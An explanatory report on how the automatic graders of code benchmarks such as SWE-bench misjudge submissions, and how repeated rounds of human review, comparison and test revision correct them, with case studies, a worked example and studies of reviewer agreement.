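# Validating automatically graded code benchmarks by repeated human review

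## How code benchmarks grade automatically, and how the grading goes wrong

A code benchmark measures how well AI models write software by giving them a fixed set of programming tasks. A program called the grader scores each answer, usually by running tests on it. Automatic grading lets a small team compare dozens of models on hundreds of tasks, but graders fail some programs that work and pass some that do not. To find these mistakes, benchmark designers ask experienced programmers to judge a sample of the same answers. The designers then examine the cases where the programmers' judgments differ from the grader's scores, revise the tests and compare again, often several times.

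### One task, from issue to score

Most of this literature discusses the format of *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in short texts called issues. A developer who fixes an issue proposes the change as a pull request and often adds tests to show that the fix works. The issue, fix and tests together provide nearly everything a benchmark task needs, so nobody has to write one from scratch. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

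One of these concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and pastes the few lines that trigger the crash. The model receives this text and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the developers' fix (the reference solution, or gold patch). Issues in SWE-bench average 195 words, while the codebases average 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files. The reference solutions change about 33 lines on average, so a good part of the work is finding where to make the change.

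The model submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. A patch can be tiny. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* includes a sample submission for another SymPy task that only adds one error type to a list of errors the code already catches. The grading software applies the patch to the project inside a container, a sealed environment that behaves the same on different machines, and runs two groups of hidden tests.

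Tests in the first group, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS, fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is applied. For the `kernS` task, the decisive line checks that the function now returns the right result for the expression in the bug report. Tests in the second group, PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the reference solution is applied, and they catch submissions that fix the bug but break something else. Only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have more than one FAIL_TO_PASS test (outliers, including one task with 1,633, raise the mean to 9.1), whereas the median task has 51 further tests for existing behaviour. A submission must pass every test in both groups to resolve a task, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

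Some failures come from the test environment rather than the code. For example, a container may not start, or a browser that a test needs may not launch. The *Evaluation Guide* lists likely infrastructure failures separately in the results but also includes them in the counts of unresolved tasks and errors, so they can lower a model's score.

### Graders that do not run hidden tests

Hidden tests suit tasks in which the model edits an existing project, because the tests can call functions whose names are already known. If a model builds a web application from nothing, the test writer cannot know what its parts will be called. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) therefore uses a browser agent, an AI system that operates a web browser. The agent follows written instructions in the finished application, clicking and typing for up to 100 steps per workflow, and the application's score is the percentage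 of workflows that pass. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar agent that returns YES, PARTIAL or NO for each test, with PARTIAL worth half a point.

A model can also act as judge, reading the submission and deciding whether it meets each item in a rubric, which is a checklist of requirements. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses this method for work that is hard to test by execution alone, such as answers to questions about a codebase. A rubric can itself be written as code. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns 2,009 rubric items for 100 tasks into small checks that a computer can run on the finished file. It grades office documents, but the same method applies to software.

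### False rejection and false acceptance

Whatever the grader, its verdict on a submission can be set beside a human one, and the pair falls into one of four cells.

| | Human reviewers judge the submission correct | Human reviewers judge the submission wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Grader fails it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

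OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task whose hidden test is almost certain to reject correct solutions. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, notices that one function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they are missing something. The test requires the code to issue a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, with exact wording. The developers chose that wording in a pull request discussion that the model cannot see, so a model could make the argument work as documented and still fail the test.

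*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a milder case. A date field in Django, a web framework, crashes when someone enters an enormous year. One reasonable fix returns the values as the user typed them, which is what the field already does with other invalid dates. But the hidden test accepts only the string `"0-0-0"`, which nothing in the issue suggests. The original developers wrote such tests to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that they never meant the tests to be a neutral standard for every possible solution.

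False acceptance occurs because a test suite tries only some of the inputs a function might receive. A submission to the `kernS` task would pass the decisive test if it returned the right answer for the exact expression in the bug report but still crashed on all similar ones. Real cases are usually less obvious. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches among those that had passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour.

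A test suite therefore only approximates correctness, and it can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the developers' tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a patch that passes may still be wrong. The claim that they are insufficient holds up well, but the Django example shows that a correct patch can also fail them.

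Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient both affect scores enough to matter. Aggarwal and Hu studied the 30 best public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had already screened. They picked out tasks whose tests seemed too strict, had an AI model loosen those tests, and regraded 2,186 failed submissions. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each entry. For comparison, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks, in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 61% probably overstates the problem somewhat, since loosened tests can also let bad code through. When Aggarwal and Hu applied the same loosening to tasks that had shown no sign of excessive strictness, 29% of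 the failed submissions passed. They also report that the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and that all 30 entries changed rank.

A little arithmetic shows how the two errors combine. Let *p* be the share of tasks a model truly solves, *r* the share of its correct submissions that the grader fails, and *a* the share of its wrong submissions that the grader passes. The reported score is

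*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

A plausible benchmark score is poor evidence that the individual verdicts are right. For example, if a grader rejected *r* = 15% of correct submissions and accepted *a* = 10% of wrong ones, a model that truly solves 40% of the tasks would also score 40%, because the errors cancel, even though 12% of the verdicts would be wrong. A model that solves 90% would score only 77.5%, and a perfect one would score 85%. As models improve, they submit fewer wrong solutions that the grader could accept by mistake, so most of the errors become false rejections.

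There is little reason to expect *r* and *a* to be the same for every model. If they were, the gaps between models would shrink by a quarter in this example, but the ranking would stay the same. But a model whose training data included the original fix may produce the exact name or message the hidden test requires, and so avoid rejections that an equally capable model would get. OpenAI found evidence of such an advantage in SWE-bench Verified.

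### Why machines grade, and why people check them

Code benchmarks receive so many submissions that it would be hard for programmers to read them all. SWE-bench Verified has 155 public entries with results for each task, and 155 entries on 500 tasks come to 77,500 verdicts. Testing the reliability of a single model can produce a similar number of submissions. OpenAI used 64 independent runs, or about 32,000 submissions, to find the tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Some benchmarks do rely on people. Trained reviewers grade the work in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, but OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive.

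Besides the cost of human review, Zhou and colleagues cite delay, subjectivity and poor reproducibility. Reproducibility matters most for a benchmark meant to last, because next year's models must be graded by the same standard as today's, and the original reviewers will have moved on. Zhou and colleagues decided against model judges for the same reason. Frontier models change quickly, and once a benchmark switches to a newer judge, its old scores may no longer be comparable with its new ones. Code that checks fixed conditions avoids this problem, but it cannot recognise a good solution that its writer did not foresee.

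Repeatability can also be mistaken for accuracy. In *SWE Atlas*, the judge model graded the same 30 responses five times and gave the same grade every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake each time. *SWE Atlas* separately compared the judge's grades with 200 rubric gradings collected from humans.

Aggarwal and Hu explain why hidden tests need the same outside check. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a failure could mean either that the patch is wrong or that the test is too strict, and rerunning the test won't settle which. Someone has to read the task description, which is written in ordinary prose and leaves gaps, and decide whether the submission does what it asks. Once people have done this for a sample, they know the error in the automatic score. Nukrai and colleagues report,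 for instance, that the browser-agent method behind *EvoWeb* had agreed with human annotators 86–94% of the time in an earlier benchmark.

Human verdicts are also imperfect. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, had a second engineer relabel five tasks without seeing the first engineer's labels. The two agreed on 85% of rubric items, about as often as the model graders agreed with the first engineer. That figure may overstate how often the engineers would agree independently, because both saw the model graders' verdict on items where those graders were unanimous.

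### What depends on the scores

The most visible use of benchmark scores is to compare models and track progress. Developers quote them when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide what to work on next. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later OpenAI audit judged roughly 30% of the tasks to be broken.

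Some scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that might help cause severe harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the policy covers before release, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", in which human experts may test the model further. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

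Under such a policy, the two grading errors have different consequences. False rejections make a model look weaker than it is and could leave it without safeguards it needs. False acceptances could lead to safeguards that a model does not need. SWE-bench was one of the evaluations OpenAI used under an earlier version of the framework, and the company screened the benchmark's tasks in 2024 because it suspected that the scores understated what its models could do. Under the framework, decisions are based on all the evidence, including how sound the evaluation methods are, and not on a score alone.

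Recent decisions show how much can depend on benchmark results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on internal evaluations of coding and cybersecurity and on expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a model named Astra. The company tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model a month later, confirmed the Critical rating for cybersecurity but placed Astra below the indicative threshold for High on a test of AI research skill. In that test, a model has to debug 41 real faults from OpenAI's own experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41, and one mistaken verdict would move the score by 2.4 percentage points.

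The same document reports that OpenAI dropped an older test of research skill after a review found that some of its problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. OpenAI also replaced the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models look for security flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, because the grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw.

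## The refinement loop, round by round

The refinement loop is the repeated cycle of human review, comparison and revision that corrects a grader.

### The steps

Benchmark papers divide and name the work differently, but a full round has eight steps.

1. Sample submissions. Take code that several models have submitted for the benchmark's tasks, and store each submission with the exact task description the model received. Keep part of this sample out of the loop until the final check.
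2. Have people grade the rest. Experienced programmers read the task description and the submission without seeing the grader's verdict. Once they have settled any differences among themselves, each submission has a human reference label and a written reason for it.
3. Run the grader on the same submissions. This produces a verdict on each one, along with the result of every test and any error messages.
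4. Compare the two sets of verdicts item by item. An item can be a whole submission or a single line of a rubric. The comparison gives an agreement figure and a list of discrepancies.
5. Assign each discrepancy a cause. Someone reads the submission, the test results and the reviewers' reasons, and decides whether the fault lies in the tests, the task description, the test environment or the human label.
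6. Revise whatever was at fault. The step ends with a new version of the tests, description, environment or label, and a note of what changed and why.
7. Rerun everything. The revised grader grades the whole sample again, including submissions on which it already agreed with the reviewers, and so produces a complete new set of verdicts.
8. Stop or go round again. If agreement meets a target chosen beforehand, move on to the final check with the held-out submissions. If not, take the new verdicts back to step 4.

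Step 7 covers the whole sample because a repair in one place can cause trouble elsewhere. In *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific programming benchmark, a fix to one problem led to a fresh audit and then to redesigned tests for six later subproblems. For every fix, a second expert had to reproduce the original defect and try to refute the repair, and some repairs failed this check.

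Aggarwal and Hu automated part of this step by having an AI model loosen strict tests. They accepted a loosened version only if at least one test still failed on the unfixed code, the reference solution passed every test, and the patches that had previously solved the task still did. The model had up to three attempts. These conditions rule out tests that accept the original bug or reject known solutions. They do not show that other wrong patches still fail, so people would still have to review some of the newly accepted patches.

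*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders for agent tasks, went through 32 rounds of revision with one proposed edit in each. Its developers kept only the four edits that raised agreement with the benchmarks' official labels on a separate set of validation tasks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each review record include the grader version, the rubric version, the model's output, the human label and the evidence needed to reproduce the decision. Without these details, nobody can tell whether agreement rose between rounds because the tests got better or because the reviewers changed their minds.

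### A worked example

The task and numbers in this example are invented. A model must write a function from this description: "Return the *k* most frequent words in a text, most frequent first. If the text has fewer than *k* different words, return all of them." The designers collect 20 submissions. Human reviewers accept 12 and reject 8. The grader agrees with them on 15, accepting 9 of the 12 and rejecting 6 of the 8, so exact agreement is 75%.

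The other five consist of three false rejections and two false acceptances. The false rejections come from a hidden test for the two most frequent words in "pear fig pear fig". The test accepts only `["fig", "pear"]`, which is in alphabetical order, but the description has no rule for ties, so `["pear", "fig"]` is just as good. Two of the rejected submissions list tied words in order of appearance, and one lists them in reverse alphabetical order. The nine that passed happen to sort ties alphabetically. The false acceptances are functions that crash when *k* is larger than the number of different words, a case that the description covers but no test checks.

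The designers change the tie test to accept either order and add a test for the ten most frequent words in "the the cat dog". When they rerun all 20 submissions, both crashing functions fail, as they should, but agreement reaches only 95% because the new test has the same ordering problem the tie test had. It accepts only `["the", "cat", "dog"]`, so it fails the submission that sorts ties in reverse and returns `["the", "dog", "cat"]`. The designers change the new test to allow "cat" and "dog" in either order, and the third run gives 100% agreement.

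They then collect 20 fresh submissions, and the reviewers label those too.

| | Both accept | Both reject | False rejections | False acceptances | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 75% |
| Round 2 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Round 3 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fresh submissions | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 85% |

Two of the fresh submissions return the right words but fail because they return them in a tuple, a Python sequence similar to a list, and the tests accept only a list. A third crashes on an empty text but passes because no test includes one. The 85% on the fresh submissions is a better guide to how well the grader will judge the next model's code than the result on the first 20, because the designers had fitted the tests to those 20.

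### Four causes and four repairs

Zhou and colleagues give the clearest written account of a real refinement loop. In their benchmark of office work, code checks the task-completion items in each rubric and 219 further items that test whether the files are usable at all.

A language model drafts each rubric and experts revise it. A coding agent then turns the rubric into a verifier, the program that checks the file, and looks for mismatches between the two. Experts review the verifier's logic item by item. After these checks, they score documents produced by AI agents, run the verifier on the same documents, and compare the results for the first time.

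They compare individual rubric items because total scores can hide errors. A completed item earns 1, 3 or 5 points, and damage to the document loses 1, 3 or 5. If a verifier wrongly awards one 3-point item and wrongly withholds another, its total matches the experts' total. The usability items matter even more, since failing any one of them reduces the task's score to zero.

When an expert and the verifier disagree on an item, Zhou and colleagues look for one of four causes, each with its own repair.

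| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The code implements the rubric item wrongly | Correct the code |
| The rubric item is ambiguous | Go back and revise the rubric |
| Experts interpret the item differently | Bring the experts to a common scoring standard |
| The task has several reasonable solutions | Extend the code to accept the other valid approaches |

The third repair changes the human scores but not the verifier. Agreement between the two can therefore rise without the verifier improving, although the revised human scores may be a better standard for judging it.

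Zhou and colleagues repeat the process until the code's scores are "sufficiently aligned" with expert judgment. They do not define "sufficiently", and they do not report an agreement figure or the number of rounds. Their account is a good guide to the procedure, but readers cannot tell from it how well the procedure worked.

An agreement figure would be useful here, because some of the benchmark's scores are puzzling. Human office workers also did the tasks. Even counting only the highest-scoring submission for each task, their average was 27.79 out of 100, and on 29% of tasks that submission scored zero. A senior expert had checked every one of these documents and sent back any that fell short. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficult tasks and penalties for unintended changes, and they acknowledge that the experts could not check every detail. That may be the whole explanation,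 but an overly strict verifier would produce the same pattern.

### Checks that cover part of the loop

Nukrai and colleagues used human review to change how they wrote tests while building *EvoWeb*, in which a browser agent tests web applications. Research engineers inspected the agent's actions, screenshots and scores from about 200 randomly sampled test runs to judge whether each run had checked what it was supposed to check. The audit was qualitative, so it produced no agreement figure.

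The review produced new rules for every test in the benchmark. Tests could no longer involve dragging, hovering, keyboard navigation or sliders, and any numeric threshold had to go into a text box. The browser agent works by clicking and typing, so it might fail a drag-and-drop list that worked because it could not drag. A rule against dragging prevents that error in every test, whereas correcting the sampled verdicts would have fixed only those runs. The new rules also mean that *EvoWeb* no longer measures whether models can build such features. A separate study of 300 runs later measured agreement with human labels.

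*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026), a benchmark of 300 Python tasks, received a different partial check. For each task, a language model had written a reference solution and several tests. Two people ran every unmodified solution against its tests and looked for errors in the solution, the tests or the task description. They corrected small slips by hand and used a language model for failures that needed substantial new code. A second evaluator then reviewed each change and reran all the tests. Each task has a label showing whether its solution ran as written, needed a model's help or needed a human correction.

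This check is a sensible minimum, since a test that rejects its own reference solution is plainly faulty. But it tries only one solution per task, so it cannot show whether the tests reject a different correct one. In the word-count example, a reference solution that sorts ties alphabetically would pass the faulty tie test, and the task would be labeled clean. The solution and the tests may also share a misunderstanding, because the same model wrote both.

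In *E2Edev* (2025), a benchmark of complete software projects, four annotators check the requirements and test cases. If their agreement falls below a threshold, a "Gold Checker" gives them detailed feedback and they annotate again. This makes the labels more consistent before anyone uses them, but it does not show how the finished tests grade a model's code.

For each of the 110 game-programming tasks in *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that the reference solution passed the tests and that the starting code failed them for the intended reasons. One AI model then attempted the task, and another reviewed the result for tests that demanded too much or had too little support in the task description. Whenever this turned up a problem, the team revised the task and repeated both checks. Two experienced game developers reviewed every task by hand only after this loop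 had finished.

### What benchmarks report about each round

Few code benchmarks publish results for each round, and even fewer report the agreement between people and the grader in every round. Papers more often give the number of defects repaired or figures from before and after the whole process.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenComputer* how many faults each round of repair fixed in programs that grade work in desktop applications. They ran an AI agent on 450 simple tasks, saved the results and had a language model judge them. In 159 runs, the grading program disagreed with the language model on at least one point, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. The first round of repair fixed 47 of the 76, the second fixed 15 and the third, the last allowed, fixed 6, leaving 8. Each round fixed a smaller share of what remained (62%, 52%, then 43%), which suggests that the easier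 faults were fixed first.

The reference in that loop was a language model, so the counts alone do not show that the programs moved closer to human judgment. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing the programs' results with human labels on 120 tasks. Agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards.

Repairs can also change a benchmark's scores considerably. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on upgrading software projects from one version to the next. Of its 115 tasks, 45 needed repair, averaging 3.1 rounds each. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 19.1% of tasks before the repairs and 30.4% after, a gain of about 13 tasks. Kimi-K2.5, a weaker model, rose from 6.1% to 7.1%. False rejections before the repairs would produce this pattern, since a weaker model has fewer correct submissions that could be rejected. But the repairs also made instructions clearer,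 and the later scores come from new runs, so either of these may explain some of the gain.

Other projects count how many rounds it takes until they stop finding defects. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which models build software projects from scratch, needed one to four rounds for each of its first 11 tasks, 28 in total. In each round, a coding agent solved the task and reviewers examined the run. They also checked that the grader rejected deliberately broken programs and an empty workspace. An author still spends one or two hours inspecting each task.

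*RuleTrek* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules rather than code, reports that 76.7% of its 240 items passed the first human review, 95.0% passed after revision and 100% passed the final validation. The final figure was bound to be 100% because the developers kept revising until every item passed. All three figures are pass rates for the items and don't measure agreement between people and a grader.

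The faults found in a round also depend on how reviewers look for them, so a clean round shows only that one method no longer finds any. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. In their second round, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised these in batches and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed. In the third round, the team compared the task instructions with the tests in a new way and examined failed runs from four agent set-ups, which led them to flag 200 tasks. Engineers rejected some of the flags, but the team eventually discarded 89 of the 200 tasks and repaired 68.

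### Repairing a task or dropping it

A human filter is a simpler alternative to the loop. Reviewers go through the tasks once, remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, and keep the rest as they are. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark made this way.

Because filtering leaves the surviving tasks unchanged, designers can recalculate older models' scores on the smaller set from saved results. But filtering shrinks the benchmark and doesn't repair the tasks that remain. It also relies on reviewers to imagine the solutions that a test might wrongly reject. Someone reading the word-count tests could easily miss the problem with ties, which becomes obvious once a correct submission fails.

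Dan and colleagues combined the two approaches, repairing some tasks and discarding others, depending largely on where the fault lay. If the tests required something that the instruction never mentioned, engineers could usually add a sentence to the instruction, and they saved 119 of 141 such tasks. If the tests checked too little, the engineers would have had to write new ones, which they generally did not do, so they discarded 33 of 34 such tasks.

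To test each correction to an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the revised instruction alone. The correction went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the instruction contains enough information for at least one competent programmer to satisfy the tests, although another might still read it differently.

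### When the task description changes

The designers in the word-count example could have repaired the task description instead of the test, by adding "List tied words in alphabetical order." The test would then be fair to future models. But three existing submissions that the reviewers had rightly accepted would break a rule that wasn't in the description their models received. The reviewers would have to either mark those submissions wrong, which would be unfair, or judge them by a different description from the one that new models receive.

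Either way, the old labels and scores no longer apply to the current task, so the designers must return to step 1 and collect new submissions and new human labels. Changing only the tests takes much less work, because the old submissions still fit the task and only need a new grade. Aggarwal and Hu could therefore regrade existing patches without running any model again. For the same reason, Wei and colleagues allowed changes to the grading programs and their documentation but kept the saved runs and the task goals fixed.

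A benchmark whose descriptions have changed is best treated as a new version. Dan and colleagues' counts imply that 167 of the 642 tasks in their release have a changed instruction. They tested 11 systems on the new version, and the best, Claude Opus 5, resolved 99.4% of the tasks, compared with the 80.3% that OpenAI reported for the old public set. The difference shouldn't be read as progress by the models, because the systems, tasks, grading software and rules on internet access also differ.

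## What the human reviewers judge, and how their verdicts are collected

The refinement loop corrects a grader until it agrees with the human reviewers, so the result depends on what the reviewers were asked and what they knew when they answered.

### The question put to reviewers

Designers usually ask reviewers whether a submission does what the task description requests, whether the project's developers would merge it (accept it into the main code), or which of two submissions is better.

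Even for simple code, the verdict can depend on whether reviewers are asked if it is correct, if they would merge it, or if they prefer it to another submission. Suppose one model's function for the word-count task always returns the right answer, but runs to 150 lines and repeats the same block four times. Another model submits ten tidy lines that crash when *k* is larger than the number of different words. Only the first function does what the description asks. A strict maintainer would merge neither. Reviewers who have to choose between them might well prefer the second, because its one bug is easy to fix. Hidden tests that pass the first function and fail the second match both verdicts on correctness but only one of the two verdicts on merging.

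*Design2Code* (2024), in which models rebuild a web page from a screenshot, asked 60 crowd workers to compare two attempts with the original page and choose the closer one. Workers checked content first, then layout, then style. Without this fixed order, one worker might choose by the text and another by the colours. These preferences are only relative, so the better of two pages may still be unusable.

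*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 browser applications, uses both kinds of question and records the answers separately. Reviewers mark each required behaviour as pass or fail, and rate the application's visual presentation as better than, the same as or worse than that of a reference version. Only the pass/fail verdicts determine whether an application succeeds.

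It also matters whether reviewers judge single behaviours or whole applications. In one of the benchmark's finance dashboards, a user who entered a transfer of −5 got a confirmation screen for $5.00, and a valid transfer failed to update the budget view. The dashboard still earned 90% of the available task score, even though users could not rely on it to transfer money. Across five models, the average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of applications met all their core requirements. Qiao and colleagues compared their automated judge with people on single behaviours, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet checked its verdicts on whole applications. Good agreement on single behaviours may not carry over to whole applications, because one wrong verdict on a mandatory behaviour can reverse an application's result.

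A fourth question is how much work a program still needs. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a scale from 0 to 5 for their benchmark, AXIOMBench. A score of 5 means the program is ready to deploy. A 4 means it works but needs minor tidying, and a 3 means it works but needs major tidying. A 2 means it has a fault that needs a minor repair, and a 1 means the repair is major. A 0 means it would be quicker to rewrite the program. Every working program scores at least 3, so a designer can still convert the score to a pass or fail.

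The first question is the right one for checking hidden tests, because those tests examine behaviour and the model had only the description to work from. A benchmark meant to measure mergeable work needs the second question and a grader that checks more than behaviour. One example is FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by a maintainer, that also covers style and project conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The significance of that difference depends on the standard used to identify false positives, since tests that check only behaviour will always look lenient to a reviewer who also cares about style.

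### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the largest direct comparison between test results and merge decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, drawn from a set of 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

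After correcting for the maintainers' own strictness and inconsistency, their merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR had mixed in 47 patches by the original human developers, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all.

METR treats this 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores are not adjusted, because all the human patches pass the tests. Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the corrected and uncorrected gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

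The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. This may be wrong because a maintainer could recognise a fix that is already part of the project, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out this uncertainty, so the gap is real but less precise than it looks.

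On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejected ones were probably close to acceptable. Maintainers of the same project evidently disagree on small points that can decide whether a patch is merged.

#### Function and style

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no figures for the overall split. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code.

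The mix also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. GPT-5 had clearly worse code quality than the Anthropic models.

As a robustness check, METR recounted the results, passing any patch that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, which suggests that about a third of it came from patches that were nearly ready. The rest came from patches that needed more work, which could have been on style as well as function.

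Only functional rejections count as false acceptances by the tests, because the tests do not check whether code is verbose and the issue text does not require concise code. METR's gap is a poor measure of how often SWE-bench Verified passes a wrong patch, because it also includes working code that maintainers disliked.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. The patches were not a random sample, and even if they had been, one such issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading of failed submissions with looser tests casts doubt on the assumption.

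#### Limits of the study

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, so the results are not a fair comparison between AI and human developers. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

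The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences could come from the projects or from the individual reviewers. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it regards this as weak evidence. When it counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

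METR itself has changed what it means by "mergeable". In *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, METR's own staff reviewed the AI submissions and marked them down for inadequate tests or missing documentation. In 2026, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write them properly. A well-written patch without tests could therefore fail the 2025 review but pass the 2026 one.

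### Agreement with and without a shared rubric

Reviewers who answer the same question can still apply different standards. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google with 52 AI-written patches for five bugs reported by Google's sanitizers, tools that watch running programs for memory errors and similar faults. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the reviewers had to decide which ones were valid fixes.

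Three of the paper's authors reviewed the patches. For each bug, each reviewer read the bug report and the original fix, wrote their own rubric and used it to mark the patches valid or invalid. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more people, was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about the root causes of bugs, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and non-functional requirements. They also sometimes misread the code.

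Each reviewer then judged the same patches with a colleague's rubric. The results suggest that the rubrics caused much of the disagreement.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, each with their own rubric | 0.19–0.39 |
| One reviewer, with two different rubrics | 0.35–0.49 |
| Two reviewers, with the same rubric | 0.53–0.84 |

When reviewers changed rubrics, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts only slightly more than two reviewers with separate rubrics agreed with each other. The three reviewers then discussed their differences and designed a standard rubric template with the bug's root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. They used it to write new rubrics for three people who had not taken part before, who reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 on the same 52 patches.

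This is good evidence that a shared rubric makes verdicts more consistent, although the patches cover only five bugs and the final comparison involves different people. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The paper's sample rubric is for a bug in which a program reads a variable before setting it, and it requires the fix to set the value in the variable's declaration, using a particular C++ feature. A patch that sets the right value in the constructor, the code that runs when an object is created, could fix the bug but fail the rubric. Reviewers who followed the rubric would agree with one another but reject working code, just as an overly strict test would.

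Shi and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended the method to 50 bugs. A language model drafted each rubric from the bug report and the original fix, then one developer edited it and another checked the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10, they loosened requirements that matched the original fix too closely.

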